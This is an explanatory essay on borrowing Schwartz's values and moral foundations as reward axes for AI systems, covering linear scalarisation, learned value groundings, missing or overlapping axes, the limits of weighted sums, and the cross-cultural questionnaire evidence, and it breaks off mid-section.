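# Choosing value dimensions as reward axes: Schwartz values, moral foundations and their cross-cultural validity

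## What value axes are and why projects borrow them from psychology

Some AI systems score behaviour on several named values, such as tradition, caring or fairness, and let a person or a community decide how much each one counts. Each separately scored value is a value axis. Many designers take their list of axes from psychology. The usual choices are the basic human values proposed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004.

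*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that re-sorts a person's Twitter/X feed by nineteen of Schwartz's values. A language model, GPT-4o, gives each post a whole-number score from 0 to 6 on every value. The user sets a slider for each value, from −1 (show less of it) to 1 (show more). The tool multiplies each score by its slider setting, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total.

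The nineteen scores are the post's reward vector and the slider settings are the weights. The multiplying and adding goes by the name of linear scalarisation:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here vᵢ is the score on axis i, wᵢ is the weight on that axis, k is the number of axes and s is the single number used to rank posts. Suppose a user sets the weight on tradition to 1 and the weight on personal security to 0.25. A post that scores 2 on tradition and 4 on personal security then gets 2 + 1 = 3. With these weights, four points of personal security count as much as one point of tradition.

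The feed tool only sorts existing posts, but the same arithmetic can train a system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives one number as its reward and learns to maximize the total. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a "utility function" turns the accumulated list into one number. Each value can have its own place in the list. A weighted sum is the easiest utility function to use because it reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, but they warn that it may fail to capture the intended behaviour. They also note that most existing algorithms work efficiently only with a few objectives, typically two to four in published work, whereas Schwartz's classic list would need ten.

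### Three decisions, one of them visible

The sliders leave one decision to the user. The designers had already decided which values would get a slider and how to judge whether one behaviour serves a value better than another. The rule for making that judgement is the value's grounding.

A value's name doesn't settle its grounding, although it seems to, which makes grounding easy to overlook. The feed tool gives a post 0 on a value if the post is unrelated to that value or contradicts it, so a post that sneers at church weddings and a post about the weather would both score 0 on tradition. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which labelled language models' answers with Schwartz's values, gave −1 to an answer that opposes a value, 0 to an unrelated one and +1 to one in line with it. Under that rule, the post about church weddings would score −1. The two projects therefore have different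 tradition axes, even though both took the value from the same theory.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues renamed several values to make the sliders easier to understand. "Interpersonal conformity" became "respect", and "face" became "reputation". The psychologists used "interpersonal conformity" to mean avoiding upsetting other people, but a person who turns up "respect" may have something quite different in mind.

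Work on learning values from people's choices separates the same three steps. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) starts with a given set of value labels, learns a grounding for each, and learns how groups of people rank the grounded values. A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines groundings so that they can differ between individuals, but then assumes that the whole society shares one grounding and lets only the priorities vary. Without a shared grounding, nobody could compare two people's priorities. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies, which are surely among the places where people most want adjustable weights.

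### Schwartz's values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups. He includes conformity, for example, because groups hold together only if their members restrain impulses that might hurt others. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen narrower ones.

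| Higher-order group | Ten classic values | Nineteen refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: thinking and acting independently | Thought: freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities. Action: freedom to decide what one does |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and change |
| Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism: pleasure and gratification of the senses |
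| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success through showing competence by social standards | Achievement: success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power: status, and control over people and resources | Dominance: control over people. Resources: control over material and social resources. Face: keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal: safety in one's own surroundings. Societal: safety and stability in the wider society |
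| Conservation | Conformity: holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Rules: obeying laws and formal obligations. Interpersonal: not upsetting or harming other people |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition: keeping up cultural, family or religious traditions. Humility: recognising how little one matters in the larger scheme |
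| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Caring: devotion to the welfare of one's own group. Dependability: being a member the group can trust |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern: equality, justice and protection for everyone. Nature: preserving the natural environment. Tolerance: accepting people unlike oneself |

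In the refined version two values straddle a border. Face lies between power and security, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

Besides listing values, the theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Achievement and power are neighbours because both advance the self. Achievement and benevolence conflict because a person busy with their own success has less to give to those who need help. Overall, the circle sets self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and openness to change against conservation.

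The order of the values around the circle also lets researchers predict how the values will correlate with other variables, which an unordered list would not. If voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and least with security, the correlations for the other values should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle.

A project that decides to use Schwartz's values still has to choose how many axes to have. Schwartz compared his circle of values to the continuum of colours, and in 1992 he called his own partition of it "arbitrary". Schwartz and colleagues accordingly tell researchers that they may work with nineteen values, ten, four or even two. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they describe, concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security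 did not. Users of a system with a single "security" axis could not ask for one kind of security without the other.

### The moral foundations

Moral foundations theory grew out of a disagreement about how many basic moral concerns people have. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality, thought there was one, justice. Carol Gilligan added care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, drawing on research in Bhubaneswar, India, argued that both had studied mainly the concerns of secular Western societies, and that people elsewhere also moralise about duty to the community and about purity and sin. According to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), Haidt and Joseph then looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. The theories they consulted included an early version of Schwartz's, and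 they settled on five concerns.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Ancestral problem behind it, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness to those who suffer or are in need | Protecting children |
| Fairness | Honest cooperation and no cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Forming coalitions that hold together |
| Authority | Respect and obedience towards legitimate rank | Getting on within hierarchies |
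| Sanctity (or purity) | Keeping body and spirit from degradation | Avoiding infectious disease |

Moral foundations theory rests on four claims, and Graham and colleagues say it would have to be abandoned if any of them proved false. First, evolution gave the moral mind a "first draft", organised before experience. Second, culture edits that draft as a child grows up. Third, moral judgement comes mostly from quick intuition, and reasoning follows. Fourth, there are several moral foundations rather than one because our ancestors faced many recurring social problems.

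An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences presents the idea of a first draft alongside an older, empiricist explanation of why moralities resemble each other. On the empiricist view, cultures everywhere have to divide power, raise children and settle disputes, and they have often found similar solutions. Schwartz derives his values from universal requirements, which is compatible with either explanation, so his theory is less risky on this point. A designer who only wants a usable list can perhaps ignore the dispute.

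Projects will find it harder to ignore how culture edits the foundations. Graham and colleagues describe two girls born with the same foundation for authority. One grows up in a traditional Hindu household, bows to elders and guests from early childhood, and as an adult bows to a respected politician without thinking about it. The other grows up in a secular American home and may learn almost no such habits. On this account, people express a universal foundation through behaviour they learn locally. A reward axis has to score behaviour, so anyone who turns "authority" into an axis must decide whose way of showing respect earns points. If the theory is right, no single answer will suit everyone.

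Graham and colleagues also say that they do not know how many moral foundations there are. They mention liberty as a likely sixth and expect the list to change. The theory's team did change it later, by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

### Descriptions put to work as objectives

Both theories describe what people value rather than prescribe what they ought to value. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, see this as an advantage of Schwartz's theory, in which no value is good or bad in itself and people differ only in how they rank values. That makes sense for a system that should adapt to its users without preaching at them.

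Psychological value lists describe what moves people, so they have to include motives that few would write into a machine's goals. Control over other people is one of Schwartz's nineteen values because many people pursue it. If a developer gives it an axis with a positive weight, the system earns reward for expressing it. Graham and colleagues list immigration and "deviant sexuality" among the things that trigger the sanctity foundation today. A developer who adds a sanctity axis has to decide whether disgust at immigrants raises the score, a decision psychologists don't face because they study that disgust without rewarding it.

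The lists are still usable, since a user of the feed tool can set dominance at −1. A value's place in a taxonomy is evidence that people hold it, but somebody still has to judge whether a system should ever promote it.

### The case for borrowing

The main rival starting point is the formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, which many developers have used to train assistants. In practice, developers often spell this out as a list of risks, such as insults, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Yao and colleagues argue that the formula and the lists are unclear about the full range of human values, hard to adapt when norms shift or situations arise that the lists do not cover, and opaque, since people cannot see which values lie behind a given answer. They propose instead a space with ten dimensions, one for each of Schwartz's classic values. An answer is a point in that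 space, and a country's outlook is a set of weights on the ten dimensions.

These complaints support different conclusions. Transparency is a reason to keep scores separate, but any list of dimensions would allow that; a system could report helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three numbers. The claim about clarity is debatable, because "Do not reveal private information" is much more precise than "universalism". Yao and colleagues themselves labelled their data with 58 more concrete items that belong to the ten values, because concrete items are easier to understand. Adaptability is their strongest point, but it holds only if the ten dimensions mean the same thing in every country.

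Another argument is that there are too many values to give each its own slider. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work that catalogued more than two hundred thousand values, rights and duties. They propose aiming for "structural coverage", which means a short list that spans the main directions in which values differ, so that most specific values are special cases of those listed. To test Schwartz's list for gaps, researchers in 18 countries added items to his survey that mattered in their own culture and that they thought might be missing. Schwartz reports that the new items correlated as expected with the existing values and pointed to no further basic value.

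He adds that nobody can test comprehensiveness definitively, and later work on the list supports this. When Schwartz and colleagues re-examined the ten values, they found humility among the survey items for tradition, although the definition of tradition did not mention it, and they made it a separate value. The health item had no consistent position. In 45 per cent of 255 samples it fell far from security, where the theory had placed it, which led them to suspect that its meaning varies a lot between cultures. The original ten values can still cover the whole circle despite such findings, because humility was already on it as part of tradition. But a user who cared mainly about humility could not have selected it on a panel of ten sliders.

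A third reason to borrow from psychology is that Schwartz's value circle predicts which values conflict. This matters because any ranking must favour some values at the expense of others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues decided against using an existing library of values, drawn from six value systems, because it did not encode these conflicts. Schwartz (2022) claims that people everywhere feel the tension between openness and conservation, and between concern for self and concern for others. To test whether a model can adapt its advice to a person's values, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the circle to pair values from different higher-order groups, then had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas around these pairs.

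The circle matters less in the scoring itself. The formula for linear scalarisation has no term for tension between values, so a user can set both tradition and stimulation to 1 and still get a score. In the feed paper's example, an imaginary user who favours caring sets the opposing values to −1 by hand. The theory of trade-offs helps people design tests and choose weights, but the formula then treats the nineteen related values as unrelated.

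The reason projects give most often is universality. Schwartz claims that people in all cultures recognise the ten values, and reports evidence for their circular structure from samples in 67 nations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) chooses his theory for its "empirical validation and comprehensive structure", and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) for its "robust cross-cultural theoretical foundations". Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, similarly recommend the moral foundations because they suit systems that must work in multicultural settings.

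Such sentences tend to imply that the evidence validating a list of values also validates the project's use of it, which may not be true. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, for example, measures models with 242 items from the World Values Survey, after marking each item as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. Schwartz's own questionnaires use different questions, so what psychologists have established about them may not apply to these items. The word "universal" can also mean three different things: that people everywhere recognise a value, that values conflict in the same pattern everywhere, or that a score of 4 means the same in Turkey as in Finland. A shared set of axes needs something close to the third.

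Projects also borrow these lists because they are convenient, though papers mention this reason with less emphasis. Schwartz's theory comes with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57-item version asks people how similar a described person is to themselves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give the questionnaire as one of their three reasons for choosing the theory, along with its clear definitions and its circular arrangement of values, and they used answers from 959 people in the United States. For the moral foundations, Zangari and colleagues review questionnaires, word lists and labelled datasets that a developer can use to train a scorer, the model that assigns the scores. These resources can save months of work, which is a good reason to start with a borrowed list, but that has no bearing on whether the list is right for the people who will live with the system. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say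 their method would work with any well-defined set of values, including one drawn up by a community for itself.

Borrowing these axes depends on three claims that still need to be checked. The first is that the questionnaires behind them measure the same thing, equally well, in every population. The second is that the lists don't omit values that some communities care about. According to Vamplew and colleagues, serving a diverse public requires objectives that include everything any stakeholder considers relevant. The third is that when a language model gives a text 5 out of 6 for "humility", the score measures humility.

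## Formal analysis: what the list of axes settles before anyone sets weights

A list of axes has some consequences that follow from arithmetic, whatever people value. Working them out requires a precise model of a society whose members share one list of values but weight those values differently. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, of King Juan Carlos University in Madrid, has built such a model with colleagues over three papers, most fully in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

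### The model, step by step

The model starts with value labels, which at this stage are only names. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that somebody has already identified every relevant value. Nothing later in the model can add a label.

The model represents behaviour as trajectories, which are sequences of situations with the action taken in each. Each label then gets a grounding, which ranks trajectories by how well they fit the value and allows ties. For safety, it might rank a drive that gives way to pedestrians above one that doesn't. Different people, whom the papers call agents, can start with different rankings.

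A reinforcement learner needs numbers, so a reward vector stands in for the rankings:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), R₂(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action and m is the number of values. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives one total per value. If the reward vector is right, each value's totals rank trajectories in the same order as that value's grounding does.

Each agent also has weights, which can't be negative and which sum to one. Linear scalarisation uses them to turn the vector into that agent's own reward. Because no weight is negative, an agent in the model can ignore a value but can't want less of it. The feed tool described earlier does allow this, since users can set a slider to −1.

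The last step sorts the agents into clusters. The model gives each cluster its own weights, while all clusters share one grounding. It uses clusters because one set of weights for everybody would misrepresent many people, and we would learn little about the society from a separate set for each person.

Three measures describe how well the result fits. All of them count the pairs of trajectories that two rankings put in a different order.

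- Coherence compares the shared ranking for a value with each agent's own ranking for it. It equals one minus the average share of pairs on which they differ.
- Representativeness compares each agent's overall preferences with those that follow from the cluster's weights. It also equals one minus the average share of pairs on which they differ.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. A low figure means that at least two clusters are nearly redundant.

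Coherence therefore concerns what a value means, and representativeness concerns what people prefer once everyone has weighted the values.

The algorithm learns from agents who compare two trajectories at a time, saying which is better on each value and then which they prefer overall. It prioritizes coherence and, subject to that, chooses clusters and weights that minimize (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). It alternates between moving each agent to its best-fitting cluster and refitting the rewards and weights, and it trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each cluster.

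### Two simulated societies and some Swiss travellers

The 2026 work on societies tests the algorithm in two simulations. In one, firefighters deal with a burning building and have two values: professionalism (following best practice) and proximity (saving lives no matter what). In the other, a car crosses a grid of roads and has three values: achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The firefighter simulation has 15 agents with five sets of weights, and the car simulation has 28 agents with fourteen sets.

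They also wrote the true rewards for the firefighters by hand. Containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Updating poor knowledge of the fire earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Evacuating people earns 1 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire gets fiercer. That score also falls by 0.1 if the firefighter already has good knowledge of the fire, which is hard to explain and may be a mistake. A grounding contains many small judgements like these, and a user who sees only the word "professionalism" can't inspect them.

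The table gives averages over ten runs, on comparisons held back from the initial training data. The baseline is an existing algorithm that learns a reward vector from comparisons but doesn't form clusters itself.

| Simulation and algorithm | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, new algorithm | 0.968 | Professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 | 0.049 |
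| Firefighters, rival | 0.922 | Professionalism 0.863, proximity 0.920 | 0.067 |
| Car, new algorithm | 0.908 | Achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 | 0.044 |
| Car, rival | 0.890 | Achievement 0.884, safety 0.750, comfort 0.649 | 0.031 |

The new algorithm usually described the firefighters with four clusters and the car society with four to six. Its closest clusters disagreed on only about 5 per cent of pairs. Sometimes two clusters with different weights led to the same policy, so changing a weight doesn't always change what a system does.

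These results are weaker evidence about real societies than the high figures suggest, because all the simulated agents judged trajectories by the same true reward vector. They agreed perfectly about what each value meant and differed only in their weights. Even so, the learned version of comfort ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently from the agents it was learned from.

The 2025 precursor, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used real choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. One set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices. Grouping the travellers into three clusters, each with its own weights, raised that to 84.5 per cent. About 262 people weighted comfort most,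 88 time and 38 cost. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample. The algorithm had no information about the purpose of a trip, so the clusters probably reflect real differences between travellers.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network to predict choices without the three values. It reached about 96 per cent, although it treated all 388 people as one person. Some of that may be overfitting, because a network with fewer constraints can also fit noise in the data. But the researchers conclude that a linear weighting of simple values is too simple to explain the travellers' preferences. On these data, people could read and adjust the weights of the value-based model, but it reproduced fewer of the travellers' choices than the second network did.

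### Sharing a list without sharing its meaning

The assumption that a society shares one grounding rests on the claim that people in many settings, with medicine as the main example, nearly agree about what values mean. In other settings they may not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness may mean balanced give and take, or an equal division of the workload. Two coworkers who both put fairness first could then want opposite things when one does the other a favour.

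The 2026 work on societies cites the World Values Survey as evidence for the model's other assumption, that weights differ a lot, since answers to the survey differ between countries. But different answers don't by themselves show that weights differ, because people who attach equal importance to respect but disagree about what is respectful would also answer differently.

A high coherence score can hide such a difference because it is an average over agents. If 90 people in a society of 100 rank behaviour one way on respect and the other 10 rank every pair the opposite way, a shared grounding that follows the majority has a coherence of 0.9. That is about as good as the figures in the car simulation, but the grounding misranks every pair for the minority.

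The error then distorts the weights. Suppose a member of the minority values respect above everything and always chooses the option he considers respectful, but the shared grounding always scores that option as the less respectful one. The weights that best fit his choices will put respect close to zero, so the system will treat him as indifferent to it. If a community uses a different word for a value than the designers do, or uses the same word for different conduct, a cultural difference in meaning will appear in the data as a difference in priorities.

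The model allows a partial remedy. Its algorithm collects each agent's judgement on each value separately, so a developer could compute coherence for each community instead of one average, and a low figure for one group would be a warning. This works only if the agents make those judgements themselves. In the Swiss data, the researchers defined the three values from the timetable and the fares, so the perfect coherence they report means that the network reproduced their definitions. If a language model does all the scoring, the tool has no information about what its users mean unless the designers collect it separately.

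### When a value has no axis

Even if everyone agrees on what the values in a list mean, the list can leave something out. Suppose a tool scores advice only on care and authority, and someone asks how to tell their ageing parents about a job abroad. Response A dwells on what the person owes their parents. Response B is a little warmer and more deferential but hardly mentions those obligations.

| | Care | Authority | Filial duty (no axis) |
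|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With weights that are non-negative and sum to one, A always gets 0.5 and B always gets 0.6. B wins whatever the user does. Now add filial duty, and let the user's true weights be 0.25 for care, 0.25 for authority and 0.5 for filial duty:

A = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

B = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

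A wins by a factor of two for this user, and it would still win for any user who gives filial duty more than one ninth of the total weight.

The two-axis tool will choose B under any formula that counts higher scores in a response's favour, because B scores higher on both axes. If the tool allowed negative weights, the user could get A by setting care and authority to −1, but would then get colder and ruder answers to every other question.

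If the tool learns weights from choices, no weights can explain why the user chose A, so the choice lowers representativeness. Low representativeness can warn a developer that something is wrong, but it can also result from noise or non-linear preferences, and it doesn't reveal which value is missing. The tool can also attribute the missing value's influence to another value. In the Swiss data, the researchers had left comfort undefined wherever one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, which was 28 per cent of cases. With one set of weights for everybody, almost all the weight went to comfort. The researchers suspect that the network used the undefined cases to fit whatever drove the choices. Anyone reading the weights would conclude that the Swiss care about comfort and hardly at all about time or money.

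Structural coverage is meant to prevent this problem. If filial duty is a special case of tradition or caring, a list with those axes should cover it. But it affects the scores only if the scorer gives A extra points on one of them. The user could then raise the weight on tradition to get more filial duty, but would also get more of everything else that counts as tradition, because filial duty has no weight of its own.

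The usual evidence for structural coverage also comes from differences between people, whereas a reward axis has to distinguish between responses. When researchers added local items to Schwartz's survey, those items correlated with his listed values across people. But people who value filial duty may nearly all value tradition while many individual responses serve one and neglect the other, so a list that spans the ways people differ can still miss ways in which behaviour differs.

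This analysis does not establish that anyone holds filial duty as a value distinct from care and authority. Algebra can prove that a list of axes rules out a preference, but determining whether people have that preference requires evidence about them, such as studies of their languages and local moralities.

### When one value has two axes

A list can also include the same concern twice. If the axes are care, kindness and fairness, and care and kindness always receive the same score, a user who weights all three equally gives two thirds of the weight to a single concern.

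| | Care | Kindness | Fairness | Three equal weights | Care and fairness only, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Response D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Removing the duplicate axis changes the winner from C to D. A user who understood that care and kindness overlap could halve their weights, but the three sliders don't show the overlap.

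A published taxonomy is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but any choice of how finely to divide values creates partial ones. Under equal weights, universalism gets 10 per cent of the total in Schwartz's list of ten values. The list of nineteen splits it into three, which together get about 16 per cent, while stimulation stays whole and drops from 10 per cent to about 5. Similarly, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality raises its share of the moral foundations from one fifth to one third. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point, because what they favour depends on how psychologists happened to divide the values.

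Overlap between axes also makes their weights harder to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as their values. Fast roads also saved fuel, so sustainability and efficiency rose and fell together. For one simulated driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on the three values, the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights led to almost the same trips and predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random routes. They are good enough for choosing routes but misdescribe the driver's values, because they give weight to sustainability when the driver gave it none. A developer who publishes learned weights as a description of a community's values should therefore first check which axes move together.

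### The case for keeping the scores apart

If the weights in a weighted sum never change, a system that receives only the sum can achieve as much as one that receives the whole vector. David Silver and three colleagues took a similar view in their 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximising a single reward can account for intelligence and that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

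Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that goals do change. A system that has only received the sum has no basis for deciding what to do when the weights change. A system that receives the separate scores can learn about other weightings while it acts on the current one, so it can adapt almost at once.

Vamplew and colleagues later used this to argue for pluralism. A system can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs in advance, then choose among them for each new user without retraining. That may be impractical for very large models, so they point to a method that needs less computation, in which developers fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective and then blend the copies' parameters in the proportions a user wants.

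The separate scores also help when one decision affects many people. Each person can have their own utility function over the same values, and a second function combines those utilities. One option is the generalised Gini function, which sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Suppose plan X gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and plan Y gives both 0.5. X has the higher plain average, 0.55 to 0.50. If the worse-off person gets a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, Y scores higher, 0.50 to 0.41. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing system that combined several values with several stakeholders in this way.

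The case for vectors is good, and most of it holds whichever list a project chooses. But vectors can't make up for a value missing from the list. If the vector has no entry for filial duty, the utility computed for someone who cares about it is wrong even before the project applies the Gini function or holds any vote.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Linear weights make values exchangeable at a fixed rate, but people often don't trade values that way. For example, a passenger might want the most comfortable ride with a safety score of at least 0.8.

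| Ride | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The passenger wants the moderate ride. It beats the fast ride only if safety gets more than 0.8 of the weight, and it beats the slow ride only if safety gets less than 0.75. No weight meets both conditions, so the system will never choose the moderate ride, even though no other ride is better on both values. The 2021 reply to Silver describes the general problem. When plotted, the options that no other option beats on every value form what economists call a Pareto front. Where the front bends inwards, no linear weighting will favour the options on it.

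The same problem arises when values matter only together. A blunt truth might score 1 on honesty and 0 on kindness, a kind lie 0 and 1, and a tactful truth 0.45 on each. A user who values honesty and kindness only together would prefer the tactful truth, but any weighted average gives it 0.45 and gives at least one of the others 0.5 or more. Multiplying the two scores instead would rank it first.

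Vetoes are stricter still, as when someone wants safety to decide every case and comfort only to break ties. A huge weight on safety comes close, but a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a tiny loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent this kind of ordering. This matters for borrowed values because many people think some of them, such as sanctity, should never be traded.

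Non-linear utility functions can handle thresholds and joint values, but Vamplew and colleagues explain that they have to be applied to the totals a system has accumulated rather than to the reward at each step, which complicates the algorithms. They would also be harder to adjust with a slider.

Another weakness of linear weights is that they depend on the exact scores as well as their order. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* proves this with three options. Option 1 scores (1, 0) on two values, option 2 scores (0, 1), and option 3 lies between them on both. An agent prefers option 1, then 2, then 3. If option 3 scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce these preferences. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), the ranking on each value is unchanged, but no weights work. Putting option 1 above option 2 requires the first weight to be larger, while putting option 2 above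 option 3 requires the second to be larger. Two scorers can therefore rank the options identically on every value and still disagree about whether any linear weights fit a person's preferences.

Units raise a similar issue. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the motorway wins even though it is worse on efficiency, the value that supposedly matters more. Measuring time in units a tenth of the size changes the efficiency scores to −18 and −21 and the totals to −38.0 and −43.2, so the city route wins with the same weights. "Twice as important" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the scales, which users rarely get to choose.

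### Sliders and the value circle

If users can set each weight freely, they can turn every value up and express no priorities, even though the value circle predicts that some values conflict. The formal model forces a choice by requiring the weights to sum to one. If ten values start at 0.10 each and a user raises benevolence to 0.28, the other nine each fall to 0.08 when they share the loss equally, so universalism loses as much as power. On Schwartz's theory, universalism would more likely have risen, because it is next to benevolence on the circle.

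A designer could link the sliders so that neighbouring values rise together and opposite ones fall. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Karanik and colleagues, which combines a person's ranking of values with a theory of how the values interact. Linked sliders would save effort and prevent some careless settings, but they would also push every user towards the typical pattern, which is unfair to someone who wants both tradition and novelty. The circle describes tendencies in what people prioritise, and a particular response, such as a new recipe for a religious feast, may still serve two opposed values. Linked sliders make more sense as a starting point that users can override.

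### The price of a longer list

Missing axes argue for a long list, but each added axis has a cost. The table shows how three quantities grow.

| Number of axes | Judgements needed for each pair (one per value, one overall) | Chance that one of two random options wins on every axis | Possible weightings in steps of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 6% | 1,001 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.2% | 92,378 |
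| 19 | 20 | 0.0004% | About 13 million |

Each added axis requires more labels. In the car simulation, each agent supplied 800 comparisons, 200 for each of the three values and 200 overall. With nineteen values, the same procedure would take 4,000. The algorithm also requests comparisons during training. At the settings listed for the firefighters, it gives 300 pairs to each of 11 agents every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, which comes to about 1.3 million pairs with three judgements each. Simulated agents can answer this many questions without tiring, but people can't, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* lists asking fewer questions among the things needed for real use.

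Suitable human data are scarce as well. Vamplew and colleagues' best example is PRISM, a dataset in which people rate language models' answers on several attributes and say how much each attribute matters to them. It is entirely in English and its participants are online workers, so it would be a weak basis for axes meant to work across cultures.

The third column of the table assumes that scores on different axes are independent. Overlap between axes raises the chance that one option will win on every axis, and conflict lowers it. If two axes are perfectly opposed, no option can win on both. Adding an axis never raises the chance, whether or not the axes are independent. With two independent axes, the list alone settles about half of all choices, because one option wins whatever the weights. With ten, nearly every choice depends on the weights, which gives users more control but also means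 that a careless setting or a noisy score does more damage. The last column matters for systems that learn policies in advance, since they have far more trade-offs to cover.

Schwartz's nested lists allow a compromise. A tool could open with a few broad axes and let users split the ones they care about, for instance security into personal and societal. To avoid double counting, the two new axes should divide the old weight between them. People who never open the finer sliders would have fewer decisions to make, but the designers would still have to build and check a scorer for each finer value.

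## Questionnaire evidence: do Schwartz's values hold across cultures?

Communities can share Schwartz's labels only if the labels mean similar things to them, however many axes a designer chooses. Psychologists have been testing this for more than thirty years, almost entirely through self-report questionnaires.

### Two ways of asking

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, which lists 56 values with a short explanation of each. Fifty-two belong to the ten broader values in his theory, and four test for a possible eleventh, spirituality. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their life, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). Before rating the values, they pick the ones that matter most and least to them, which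 helps everyone use the scale in a similar way.

Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because people may not be able to compare some goals directly, such as health and social order. A system with adjustable weights requires that comparison. Schwartz also included a rating of −1, for values a respondent opposes, because one culture may reject what another admires.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire asks respondents to compare themselves with other people, which avoids the odd task of rating "social power" or "a varied life" in the abstract. One of its portraits for self-direction describes someone who likes to do things "in her own original way". The questionnaire never uses the word "values". It has versions with 40, 21 and 57 portraits, and their results differ.

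### From answers to a circle

Neither questionnaire mentions the value circle. Researchers look for it in the pattern of answers, using a method called multidimensional scaling:

1. They calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates across respondents.
2. A program places the items as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated items close together and negatively correlated items far apart.
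3. The researchers divide the map into regions and check whether the items for each value share a region, and whether the regions follow the predicted order.

If people who value wealth more than most also tend to value social power, those two items will appear close together. "Helpful" should appear on the opposite side.

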